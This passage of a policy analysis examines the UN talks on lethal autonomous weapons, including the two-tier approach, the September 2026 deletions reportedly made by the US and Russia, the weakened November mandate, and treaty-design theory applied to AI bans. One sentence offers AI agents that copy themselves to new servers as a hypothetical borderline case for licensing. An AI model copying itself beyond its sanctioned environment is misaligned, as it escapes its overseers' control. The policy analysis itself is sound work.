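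Of the eight firm opponents of 2020, France made the clearest change. Australia, South Korea, the UK and the US accepted both tiers in a text without legal force, while Russia and Israel voted against the 2026 resolution. The second tier has not visibly reduced opposition to a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, told Newsweek in November 2026 that about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. The coalition listed eight in 2020, but it may have applied a stricter test then, since it counted only "firm" opponents.

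### What else could explain the rise

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza made the subject less hypothetical. Blanchard and Goussac suggest that a lack of public outrage may explain the slow response to the warnings of 2010 to 2013. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots was citing the arrival of autonomous weapons on the battlefield as a reason to negotiate at once. (The best-known reports from Gaza concern software that recommends targets to officers. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but it probably added to the alarm.)

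The dates help separate the effect of the wars from that of the second tier. The Red Cross, France and Germany all published their two-tier positions in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the wars cannot explain why France and Germany first accepted the structure. Support for treaty negotiations came later. The seven-state paper of 2022 did not call for a treaty, but by October 2026 France, Germany and Norway all wanted a negotiating mandate. Battlefield use is a plausible cause of that later support.

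War could also have pushed governments the other way, by showing them how useful the weapons are. But according to Stop Killer Robots, some of the states behind a 2025 joint paper calling for negotiations on the rolling text have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Those states would have had little reason to back a complete ban, so their support is among the better evidence that a permitted category mattered.

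The effect of campaigning is harder to separate from that of the second tier, because the campaigners changed their message. By July 2020 Stop Killer Robots had 165 member organisations in 65 countries, but after seven years only thirty states wanted the ban it sought. It later described the need for "a two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations" as common ground among states and a good enough basis for negotiations. In October 2023 the Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly asked states to conclude a treaty with both prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a forum in New York that six governments, the institute, the Red Cross and the UN's human rights office sponsored two months before the review conference. The same organisations were applying pressure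 and promoting the two-tier design, so nobody can say how the pressure would have worked with a plain ban.

Vague wording raised some of the totals. Both the expert group's mandate and the First Committee resolution refer to "an instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. Support fell as the proposals became more specific. In the autumn of 2026, 163 states voted for negotiations on "an instrument", 98 supported a binding one or were open to it, 50 asked for a strict mandate, and about a dozen backed a one-year deadline. Part of the drop from 163 to 98 reflects who could take part, since every UN member can vote in the First Committee but the CCW has only 128 parties. The rest of the decline suggests that many governments liked the general idea more than any particular commitment.

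A vote in the First Committee also has few consequences for a government. The resolution is not binding, and it could not start negotiations because only the CCW's parties could decide to do so. If about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument and only five voted no, several opponents abstained, stayed away or voted yes.

The vote is still some evidence. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea thought it mattered enough to vote against. Between 2023 and 2026, the request also grew from collecting opinions to opening negotiations without losing votes. But 152 states had already voted yes in 2023, before the chair had started drafting the rolling text, so the later vote could hardly show a new group of supporters.

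### How much the second tier can explain

On paper, support rose from 30 states to 130. Much of that difference arises because the question changed. A government that wants binding regulation but no ban counts towards the 130 and would not have counted towards the 30. The second tier explains much of the rise only in the sense that it gave governments something they could support without endorsing a full ban.

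The second tier could have won over far fewer than 130 states. Only 97 countries had explained their views by August 2020, so at least 33 of the 130 had no stated position to change. Of the 97, 30 already wanted a ban. About two dozen of the other 67 belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which had asked for binding prohibitions and regulations in 2018, and four more (Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States) still reject a treaty. That leaves fewer than 40 countries that could have moved from doubt or opposition to supporting a binding instrument. Some of them may not have moved, and a few members of the movement may have had doubts, as India did.

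Within that group, the second tier seems necessary to explain the shift by France, which had refused a ban and accepted one only after proposing to keep most useful weapons legal. It probably helped in Norway, which asked for both tiers by name. The case is weaker for Germany and Belgium. German ministers and the Belgian parliament had both endorsed a ban by 2018, so their governments hesitated more over the treaty than over the breadth of the prohibition. The wars and the approaching deadline may have mattered more to them than the second tier did.

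The second tier did best at winning acceptance of the two-tier structure. Within about three years, four of the eight firmest opponents of a treaty put their names to a text with both prohibitions and regulations. Battlefield use or a low-stakes vote in New York does not easily explain that change. But the four accepted the structure on the condition that the text created no new obligations.

Counting states also understates the importance of those that stayed out. In 2020 Human Rights Watch named six countries as investing heavily in autonomous weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three of them voted against the resolution of October 2026, and the UK did not join the 50-state call for a mandate. Support for a legal instrument was also lower among the 26 states most active in the March 2026 session (half) than among all countries (about two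 thirds). Automated Decision Research found that 13 of the 26 supported one, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

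## What happened to the two tiers when the text was negotiated?

Both tiers lost content in September 2026, in the last week of the expert group's talks, and the mandate that governments agreed in November mentions neither tier. The consensus rule, which gives every government a veto, explains these losses better than the two-tier design does, although the design may have made them harder to see.

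Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, proposed the rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. The group met for ten days a year until September 2026, and the chair kept rewriting the draft as delegations commented. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, and revisions of one part from that September. None of these drafts committed any government, and the December 2025 version opens with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore leave a clause it disliked in the draft for years without accepting it.

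### What the December 2025 draft would have banned

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) contains four prohibitions. Two restate humanitarian law. One forbids the use of autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, strike indiscriminately or otherwise cannot comply with the law. The other forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects.

Another clause prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit. The word "anticipated" could have added a further test, which a weapon with erratic software might fail even when its user confined it to a small area. But a government could also argue that the clause changed nothing, because it refers back to humanitarian law.

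The remaining prohibition went further beyond existing law. It said that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and countermeasures. Humanitarian law mostly governs what armies do in war. This clause would have covered manufacturing and arms sales in peacetime, though it would not have made any additional weapon illegal to use.

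The draft omits the ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons that the Red Cross had wanted since 2021. It protects civilians but leaves soldiers as lawful targets. The closest provision to a ban recommends that states restrict the weapons' targets to "military objects", which would exclude soldiers if read literally.

The recommendation belongs to the regulated tier, where most of the verbs are weak. Human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that armies comply with international law, which describes a necessity without ordering anyone to do anything. States "should" then achieve this control through a list of measures:

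- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks
- no significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or neutralises itself
- a defined perimeter, and use only against military objects

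The draft also uses "should" for testing, training, legal reviews and precautions against bias. For legal reviews, this is weaker than the law that already binds many governments, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to review new weapons. The draft keeps "must" for a few duties, such as ensuring that individuals are accountable and investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

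These verbs mattered even though the whole text was non-binding. Many governments expected to turn the draft into a treaty, and a clause first written with "should" would probably have been hard to strengthen later.

The draft would have allowed the Beta-100, the drone from SIPRI's exercise, which hunts soldiers and operates without a radio link. Its commander chooses the trench line and the time limit, so its effects are arguably foreseeable. A self-destruct timer would satisfy the measure on deactivation. The drone would conflict only with the recommendation about military objects, which a government could decline to follow.

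### The last week of the expert group

The draft also gained wording before it lost any. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the expert group finished. In it, Ireland recalls that the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 recognised the need for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. (A traceable weapon leaves a record that investigators can use to work out who or what caused an attack.) Brazil said at the same meeting that every earlier version had included such references. The December draft doesn't contain those words, although it asks states to ensure that commanders can anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

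On Thursday 3 September, with a day and a half left, the chair circulated a revised draft without the clause on manufacture and transfer. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session, records the explanation that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and that replacing it with "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. The chair therefore dropped the clause and suggested that negotiators might take it up in a future instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted its removal.

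Most delegations that spoke that day were ready to accept what remained. South Korea and Canada could accept the text as it stood, France could live with it, and Australia and Japan broadly supported it. Four of those five had sponsored the non-binding draft articles of 2023. Switzerland called the text a minimum and warned that further deletions would put the whole package at risk.

Switzerland also listed three tests for the text: whether it was legally sound, whether it kept the logic of prohibiting some systems and regulating others, and whether it could support the next phase of work. The US delegate adopted the same tests and thought the draft did well on the second and third. The delegate saw the remaining problem as "really a technical exercise" of stating the law accurately, since governments belong to different treaties and disagree about what the law requires.

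The negotiation went well beyond correcting legal terms. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that the US and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources. Two diplomats also said that the US had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position on the draft.

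The Washington Post published a fuller account on 26 September, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to IANS's summary, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, a provision on ethical considerations, and another for human review of AI-identified targets before an attack. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

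Neither government answered the Post's questions. Other delegations' statements at the preparatory meeting confirm many of the deletions, but not who made them. Austria attributed "partly fundamental changes" to "a few delegations" without naming any. Still, Reuters and the Post identified the same two governments, and the Post had seen documents.

The table compares the December draft with the report the group adopted, as delegates and Human Rights Watch described it.

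| Provision | Tier | Verb in December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Prohibited | "is prohibited" | Kept in some form |
| No use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibited | "is prohibited" | Removed |
| No manufacture or transfer of unlawful weapons | Prohibited | "shall" | Removed by the chair before the last day |
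| Human judgement and control | Regulated | "is needed" | Kept, with different wording |
| Human approval of significant changes to the mission | Regulated | "should" | Removed |
| Legal review of modified weapons | Regulated | "should" | Removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Regulated | "should" | Removed |
| Measures against bias | Regulated | "should" | Kept, though Mexico wanted firmer wording |
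| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Regulated | Not yet in the text | Added by June, then removed |

The regulated tier lost more provisions, but the prohibited tier lost two of its original four, the only two that might have added to existing law. Brazil considered the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects an existing obligation, so it complained that the report now fell short even of what states are already bound to do. The Red Cross told the meeting that this ban had had broad support throughout the talks. It also regretted that the report mostly recalled general principles instead of giving developers and armies specific guidance.

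The wording on human control changed, which could matter to lawyers. In a statement to the September session, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Delegates describing the adopted report spoke of "control and human judgment". In that phrase "human" applies only to "judgment", which leaves some room to argue that control by software is enough. France understood the report to confirm that humans exercise the control.

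Human Rights Watch had also welcomed a reference to "applicable international law" because the phrase covered human rights law as well as humanitarian law. The chair presented the final version as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That wording gives less support to those who want the rules to cover police use of these weapons.

Some governments limited the report further by recording how they understood it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated just before the final closed session that the text created no new obligations and that "must", wherever it appeared, reflected only the obligations each state already had. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, added that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty. The chair agreed to put the statement on record. A government could therefore join the consensus while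 denying that the report's strongest verbs committed it to anything new.

The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The official adoption date is Friday 4 September, but AFP reported that countries reached agreement on Saturday (*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

Delegates disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France said that the report confirmed the combination of prohibitions and regulations, and Spain said that every delegation had come to accept it, but Cuba listed it among the things missing from the text. The delegates may have been judging different things. The report still had both prohibitions and regulatory measures, but the prohibitions, as delegates described them, added little or nothing to what the law already forbade.

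In den Bosch nevertheless called the report "a monumental result". The report contained the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon and recognised the need for control and human judgment. Germany thought it excellent given how many ways the talks could have failed. Norway said it had clear shortcomings but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations, because delegates could return to the missing provisions then.

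### From a protocol to an instrument

That argument depended on the Review Conference agreeing to negotiate. The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. Løvold traced the wording of the proposed mandate through the week:

1. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
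3. On Friday afternoon, a new version proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", which would specify and codify existing law and develop further rules "where appropriate".
4. During the night, this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the screen showed "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
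6. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, Løvold writes, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty.

Changing "protocol" to "instrument" gave up the commitment to binding law, and changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" avoided describing the next stage as a negotiation. The last deletion removed the requirement that the instrument contain either tier. The new text still allows prohibitions, but their supporters will have to secure agreement on them again.

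JURIST reported that the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will then recommend whether states should adopt a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Adopting a protocol will again require consensus.

This was a large retreat from the majority's proposal but a small advance on the previous mandate. The 2023 mandate, which United Nations (2025) reproduces, was only to "further consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself. The 2023 mandate did not mention prohibitions and restrictions either, so the last deletion removed something the majority had hoped to add.

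### The American and Russian reasons

The United States argued that humanitarian law already provides a framework for the conduct of war. According to Le Poidevin, it wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and a senior diplomat said its position had hardened in the previous six months. India, Russia and Turkey supported this view. At the preparatory meeting, the US delegation asked for several years of further work on how existing rules apply, small groups to examine legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It said the technology was changing quickly and the experts needed to keep up.

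Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for any "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It too considered existing law sufficient, and added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide the "specific forms and methods". That would leave little for an international regulated tier to cover, since such a tier is mainly meant to specify the forms of control.

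The United States spoke approvingly of a structure with prohibitions and regulations as long as the text stated the law as Washington understood it, while Russia opposed adding either. Løvold reports that the Russian head of delegation also claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Delegates in the corridors suspected this was a tactic.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. According to JURIST, the Swiss government noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press via ABC News,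 2026).

The Red Cross regretted that the conference "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It had already told the preparatory meeting that the expert group's task was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument. The Swiss defence is a fair account of what the rules allowed, but it doesn't address the Red Cross's objection that two more years may pass without binding rules while armies develop and use the weapons.

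### Did the second tier invite the cuts?

Both tiers shrank in September, when the group dropped both the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects and the requirement that permitted weapons be predictable. A second tier could weaken a ban by letting negotiators take weapons they want to keep off the prohibited list and offer safety conditions in exchange. If that had happened in September, the regulated tier should have grown as the prohibited tier shrank.

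One deletion looks a little like such a trade, but nobody appears to have offered stronger conditions in return for removing the ban. The adopted report keeps part of the idea behind the ban as a condition, through measures to ensure that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but the December draft already contained both the ban and similar conditions. The chair also refused to turn the clause on manufacture from a prohibition into a recommendation, because a recommendation could have undermined existing law.

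The November deletion is stronger evidence, because Russia reportedly objected to both "prohibitions" and "restrictions". If it had objected only to bans, it could have struck out "prohibitions" and kept "restrictions".

The timing also suggests that the consensus rule explains the deletions. The rolling text had two tiers from the start, yet provisions stayed in it for months or years before being deleted in the final days. Until then, no government needed to use its veto, because the draft bound nobody and the chair could include wording that most delegations liked. On the last day, each government had to decide what it would formally accept, and the United States and Russia could refuse to agree to any report without deletions.

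The majority could also have refused the weaker text. In September, Austria, Brazil and Ireland all said that simply extending the group's old mandate would be inadequate. But if the November conference had agreed on nothing, the majority would have lost the mandate for further work, while existing law, which Washington and Moscow considered sufficient, would have stayed in force. The majority therefore had more reason to compromise. This imbalance did not depend on the number of tiers, so it would also have affected talks on a complete ban.

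Changes within the United States may have added to the pressure. 凤凰网 reported that the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva, including one on human judgement. The US government had therefore accepted comparable rules for its own forces. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, but the new version had still not appeared in late September. The government may have wanted to avoid international wording that would limit the revision, or objected to any outside commitment. It could have had either motive even if the text had no second tier.

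Under the consensus rule, an attempt at a complete ban would probably have produced no text. A ban on every autonomous weapon would have needed the agreement of the same two governments, and also of others, such as France, that accepted two tiers only because most of their weapons would remain legal. The talks might instead have kept a single prohibition, with no regulated tier, and diluted it by defining the banned weapon so narrowly that no army would have minded giving it up.

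Consensus does not always have this effect, since it also produced the ban on blinding lasers. A veto becomes a problem when a government that holds one wants the weapon or wants to keep the option of building it. In the Finnish briefing paper *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) judges that innovation, military advantage and great-power status appear to matter most in this case.

The second tier may still have contributed in two smaller ways. First, a text with testing, traceability, human review and a dozen other conditions gives states more to dispute than a one-line ban. Second, delegations with ten lawyers had an advantage in negotiating such a detailed text, especially during a session of nearly 15 hours, and small delegations would have found a shorter one easier to defend.

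The structure also let governments support the two-tier approach while removing much of its content. On Thursday the United States praised the draft for combining prohibitions with regulation, and by Friday night it had helped delete parts of both. Governments that had worked for the approach could say it had survived, because the report still had something under each heading. If the draft had contained only prohibitions, the loss of two of the four would have been harder to overlook.

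Under majority voting, the September draft would probably have kept its fuller wording. Many delegations had said on Thursday that they were ready to accept it, and Ireland said that a majority of the CCW's parties had called for negotiations that week. Removing the regulated tier while keeping the consensus rule would not have overcome Russia's objection to new prohibitions. But a majority vote could not have made Russia or the United States join the resulting treaty. At the preparatory meeting, Singapore said that a binding instrument would "hardly be considered effective" if states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed outside it.

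## Why would adding regulation to a ban change who joins?

A government that joins a ban agrees not to build certain systems in exchange for the same promise from other members. Regulating the permitted systems adds other burdens and benefits, so a government that would refuse the ban alone may accept the two together. Adding regulation also gives negotiators new ways to narrow the ban.

### What governments can gain from the second tier

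Suppose a treaty bans AI systems that can design biological weapons and contains no other rules. A company that trains a model on virus data to develop vaccines can't be sure its model is legal, and its government may reject the treaty to protect that work. Licensing rules for biological models would let the company find out whether its model is legal before paying to train it. Bruun similarly thinks restrictions on autonomous weapons can clarify how humanitarian law applies to them.

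A licence is better at establishing that a system is legal than that it is safe. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute stated that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe (cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). A regulator could therefore license a model that later turned out to cross the red line.

Companies could also save money if governments accepted each other's certificates. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), certified systems get easier access to foreign markets, and their developers avoid some of the cost of proving the same thing in several countries.

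A regulated tier can also protect companies from less careful competitors. If one government makes its developers run expensive safety tests, developers elsewhere can release models sooner. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an arms race in which no company or country can slow down alone. A ban does little to change this race, because most of the competition is over models the ban would permit. Under a regulated tier, rivals in member states would have to pay for similar tests.

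But this only helps if the rivals join. If a country's main competitor stays outside, adding regulation could make joining less attractive than it would be under a plain ban, since the country's companies would bear extra costs on all their frontier models instead of just giving up a few.

Members can also reserve some benefits for each other. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, distinguishes benefits that members can withhold from outsiders from those they cannot. Members mostly cannot withhold the safety that comes from a ban. If they stop building a dangerous system, a country that refused to join also becomes safer, without giving anything up. But members can exclude outsiders from a shared testing laboratory.

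The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed offer joint research, shared AI technology and trade as incentives to join. In one of them, by Trager and others, an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares such import restrictions to aviation, where states refuse flights from jurisdictions without international certification. Members could also use trade penalties to support a ban alone, but regulating permitted systems makes the penalties easier to use because the rules cover products that companies sell, and inspectors would already be checking those products.

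Countries without frontier developers would probably gain most from shared testing and technology. A country that hosts the leading AI companies already has the models and the people who test them, so it might care more about gaining customers. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that sharing AI could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market.

Finally, regulating permitted systems can make a ban easier to defend at home. A minister who signs a treaty against "dangerous AI" may seem to be condemning the country's own AI companies. If the treaty also has rules for permitted models, the minister can say those companies do lawful, supervised work. This could help even if the ban stays just as strict.

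### How the second tier can weaken the ban

In *Arms and Influence*, the American strategist Thomas Schelling discussed why armies did not use poison gas in the Second World War. He called the rule "no gas" "simple and unambiguous", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and in what circumstances (passage reproduced in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*). Regulating permitted AI systems raises similar questions about every system near the edge of the ban.

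For example, negotiators might disagree about AI agents that copy themselves to a new server when the old one fails. If they could only ban these agents or leave them unregulated, a government that thought them too dangerous to leave unregulated would have to argue for a ban. With a regulated tier, it might settle for licensing instead, and the ban would then cover less.

But the negotiators might have left the agents unregulated, in which case the licence would be an improvement. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, similarly argued that some autonomous weapons need constraints but not an outright ban. So whether the second tier weakens a ban depends on what negotiators would have done without it, which outsiders can rarely establish.

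A second tier also gives reluctant governments a more respectable position, because they can oppose the ban and still call themselves supporters of strict regulation. A government that rejects a plain ban has to explain why it wants no new rule at all. In *Balancing the lopsided debate*, Jevglevskaja and Liivoja think it is a mistake to refuse to discuss the benefits of autonomous weapons, though they observe that many people see any such discussion as a way to legitimise the weapons and so obstruct a ban. Negotiators of a regulated tier could hardly avoid that discussion, because they have to decide which uses to permit.

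Licensing could also make the ban harder to extend later, because companies that had invested in licensed products would oppose moving them to the prohibited list. But regulators would see test results that governments might otherwise never get, and some of those results could justify a new prohibition.

Adding regulation to a ban also gives governments more to trade. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, analysed how adding issues to a negotiation can create or enlarge the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but can also shrink or eliminate it. For instance, a government might accept the testing rules that others want in return for an exception to the ban, though the Geneva talks showed little sign of such a trade. Or it might be willing to sign the ban but refuse the whole treaty because the regulated tier would let foreign inspectors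 into its laboratories.

### Do stricter treaties have fewer members?

Political scientists have studied this problem more generally, as a possible trade-off between a treaty's depth and how many states join. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, define depth as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a ban on an alarming system is shallow if nobody intends to build it.

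Downs and colleagues responded to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even without enforcement. They compared relying on this finding to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music. Similarly, states may comply mainly because they choose treaties that demand little.

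Downs and colleagues illustrated the need for enforcement with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. Deep agreements might therefore work better if they exclude states that are likely to cheat. Downs and colleagues wrote "We do not know" when they asked whether there is a real trade-off between depth and membership, although scholars often cite the article as support for one. In a 1998 article that Gilligan quotes, they went further and claimed that large agreements that start with few members tend to become deeper.

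Gilligan argued that the trade-off arises when a treaty makes every member adopt the same policy. Suppose eleven countries are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most, and treaty members choose a common limit by majority vote. If all eleven join, they adopt the sixth country's preferred limit. If only the first five join, they adopt the third country's, which is stricter.

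The result changes if each country can have its own limit. In Gilligan's numerical example, four countries would each choose a pollution level of 1 without a treaty, and a fifth would choose 2. One of the four proposes the treaty and so gets better terms than the other three. The table compares a treaty among the four with a treaty among all five.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth country | Treaty with all five |
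|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing country | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Including the least willing of the five countries makes the treaty deeper overall, because three of the others cut much further in return for its modest cut. But that country would be even better off if the other four signed without it, since it could keep polluting and still benefit from their cuts. Gilligan sets this problem aside by assuming that nothing takes effect until every invited state accepts.

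An AI red line produces the trade-off because it holds every member to the same limit, zero. If one member could build a few of the banned systems, the treaty would no longer contain a red line. The rules for permitted systems can be more flexible. For example, countries with frontier developers might have to run a licensing authority, while others would only have to report large computing projects. This flexibility could partly compensate a reluctant state for accepting an inflexible ban.

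Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a treaty offering every state the same terms wastes incentives, because the burden of complying differs between states. Tailoring the terms to each state avoids this waste but requires negotiating many separate deals.

The best data on actual membership come from environmental treaties. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global treaties and protocols that any country could ratify. They compared each treaty's features with the number of countries that had ratified it by 2006, adjusting for its subject and how long it had been open. Treaties with specific quantitative targets had 30 per cent fewer ratifications than otherwise similar ones. Provisions on monitoring and enforcement were not associated with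 a significant difference, while treaties with a procedure for settling disputes had 29 per cent more ratifications. Treaties that offered financial or technical assistance to all members had 79 per cent more, and those that offered it to developing countries had 648 per cent more.

These results give some support to both sides of the argument about two tiers. A red line resembles a specific target, which may deter states, while a regulated tier could offer assistance that attracts them. But the 648 per cent figure probably overstates the effect assistance would have on any particular treaty. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that assistance is most likely to be included in treaties that need both rich and poor members, which might have attracted many members anyway. They also suspect that many of the monitoring and enforcement provisions have little force, which would explain why they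 did not deter states from joining.

Two other limits matter more for AI. The data include only concluded treaties, so they cannot show how many deeper proposals failed in negotiation, the stage at which the autonomous weapons talks have stalled. The study also counts every ratification equally, although assistance had the strongest effect among the poorest countries, few of which are likely to host frontier AI companies.

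### An invented example with ten states

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten states consider a treaty, and each joins if the treaty's total value to it is above zero. Four campaigning states want a ban, four are undecided, and two host most frontier AI development. The full ban is worth +3 to each campaigning state, -1 to each undecided state and -4 to each frontier state. Regulation of permitted systems adds 1, 2 and 1 respectively. A narrower ban would be worth +1, 0 and 0 respectively.

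| | Full ban alone | Full ban with regulation | Narrower ban with regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to each campaigning state (group has 1% of activity) | +3 | +4 | +2 |
| Value to each undecided state (group has 9%) | -1 | +1 | +2 |
| Value to each frontier state (group has 90%) | -4 | -3 | +1 |
| Members | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Coverage | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Adding regulation doubles the membership by winning over every undecided state, but 90 per cent of frontier development would still take place outside the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft agreement, puts coverage first for this reason, starting with the United States and China as the parties whose participation is key.

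All ten states join under the narrower ban, but they would also have joined a treaty with no ban, because every group benefits from regulation. The frontier states accept the narrower ban because they lose nothing by it, which suggests that it forbids nothing they wanted to do and is therefore what Downs and colleagues call shallow.

The other states might also be able to bring in the frontier states by compensating them. With the full ban and regulation, the two frontier states lose 3 points each, while the other eight states gain 20 points in total. If the eight could transfer some of that gain, for example through access to their markets, they could make up the frontier states' 6-point loss and still be better off. Real governments can't transfer value so neatly, and they might not agree on who should provide the compensation.

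The example also leaves out how each state's decision affects the others. Campaigning states would be unlikely to value a ban at +3 if it covered only 1 per cent of development. A frontier state might put its loss at 4 mainly because it fears its rival will stay outside, so the loss could fall sharply if both joined together.

The size of the leader's advantage matters too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign may depend heavily on this gap. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the choice as a race between two states. A state that expects to win may refuse to join, but even a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning can have good reason to join if it thinks the race is dangerous enough.

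In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, the leader values an equal agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5 and losing it at 0. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the leader stays out of the agreement. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which the leader also values at 0, racing is worth only 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, and the leader joins. The trailing state could also offer concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1 to the leader. A regulated tier could include such concessions, and its shared tests might raise or lower the leader's estimate of the danger.

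The voting rule could also change the outcome. If the ten states decided by consensus, the two frontier states could block the treaty with eight members, and the others would have to choose between the narrower ban and no treaty. If willing states could proceed alone, the campaigning states might prefer the full ban with eight members, worth +4 to each of them, to the narrower one with ten, worth +2. They might also hope that the others would join later. In the model in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, a coalition can start small and grow. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between breadth and depth affects initial trade agreements but should not affect follow-up ones. Frontier AI has no initial treaty to build on, so negotiators would probably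 face the full trade-off.

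## How have bans fared in treaties that also permit and regulate?

Most treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons lacked either strict rules or powerful members. The United States, Russia and China accepted rules that let them keep most of their weapons, and stayed out of treaties that would have required them to give those weapons up. But nearly every country, including all three, joined the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which paired a total ban with regulation of civilian industry.

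Much of the difference seems to come from what the second tier permits. Under the chemical treaty, companies can make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, but nobody can have a chemical weapon. The rules on mines and incendiaries permit some versions of the weapons themselves.

The table compares five treaties and a draft that failed.

| Instrument | Members | US, Russia and China | Bans outright | Permits |
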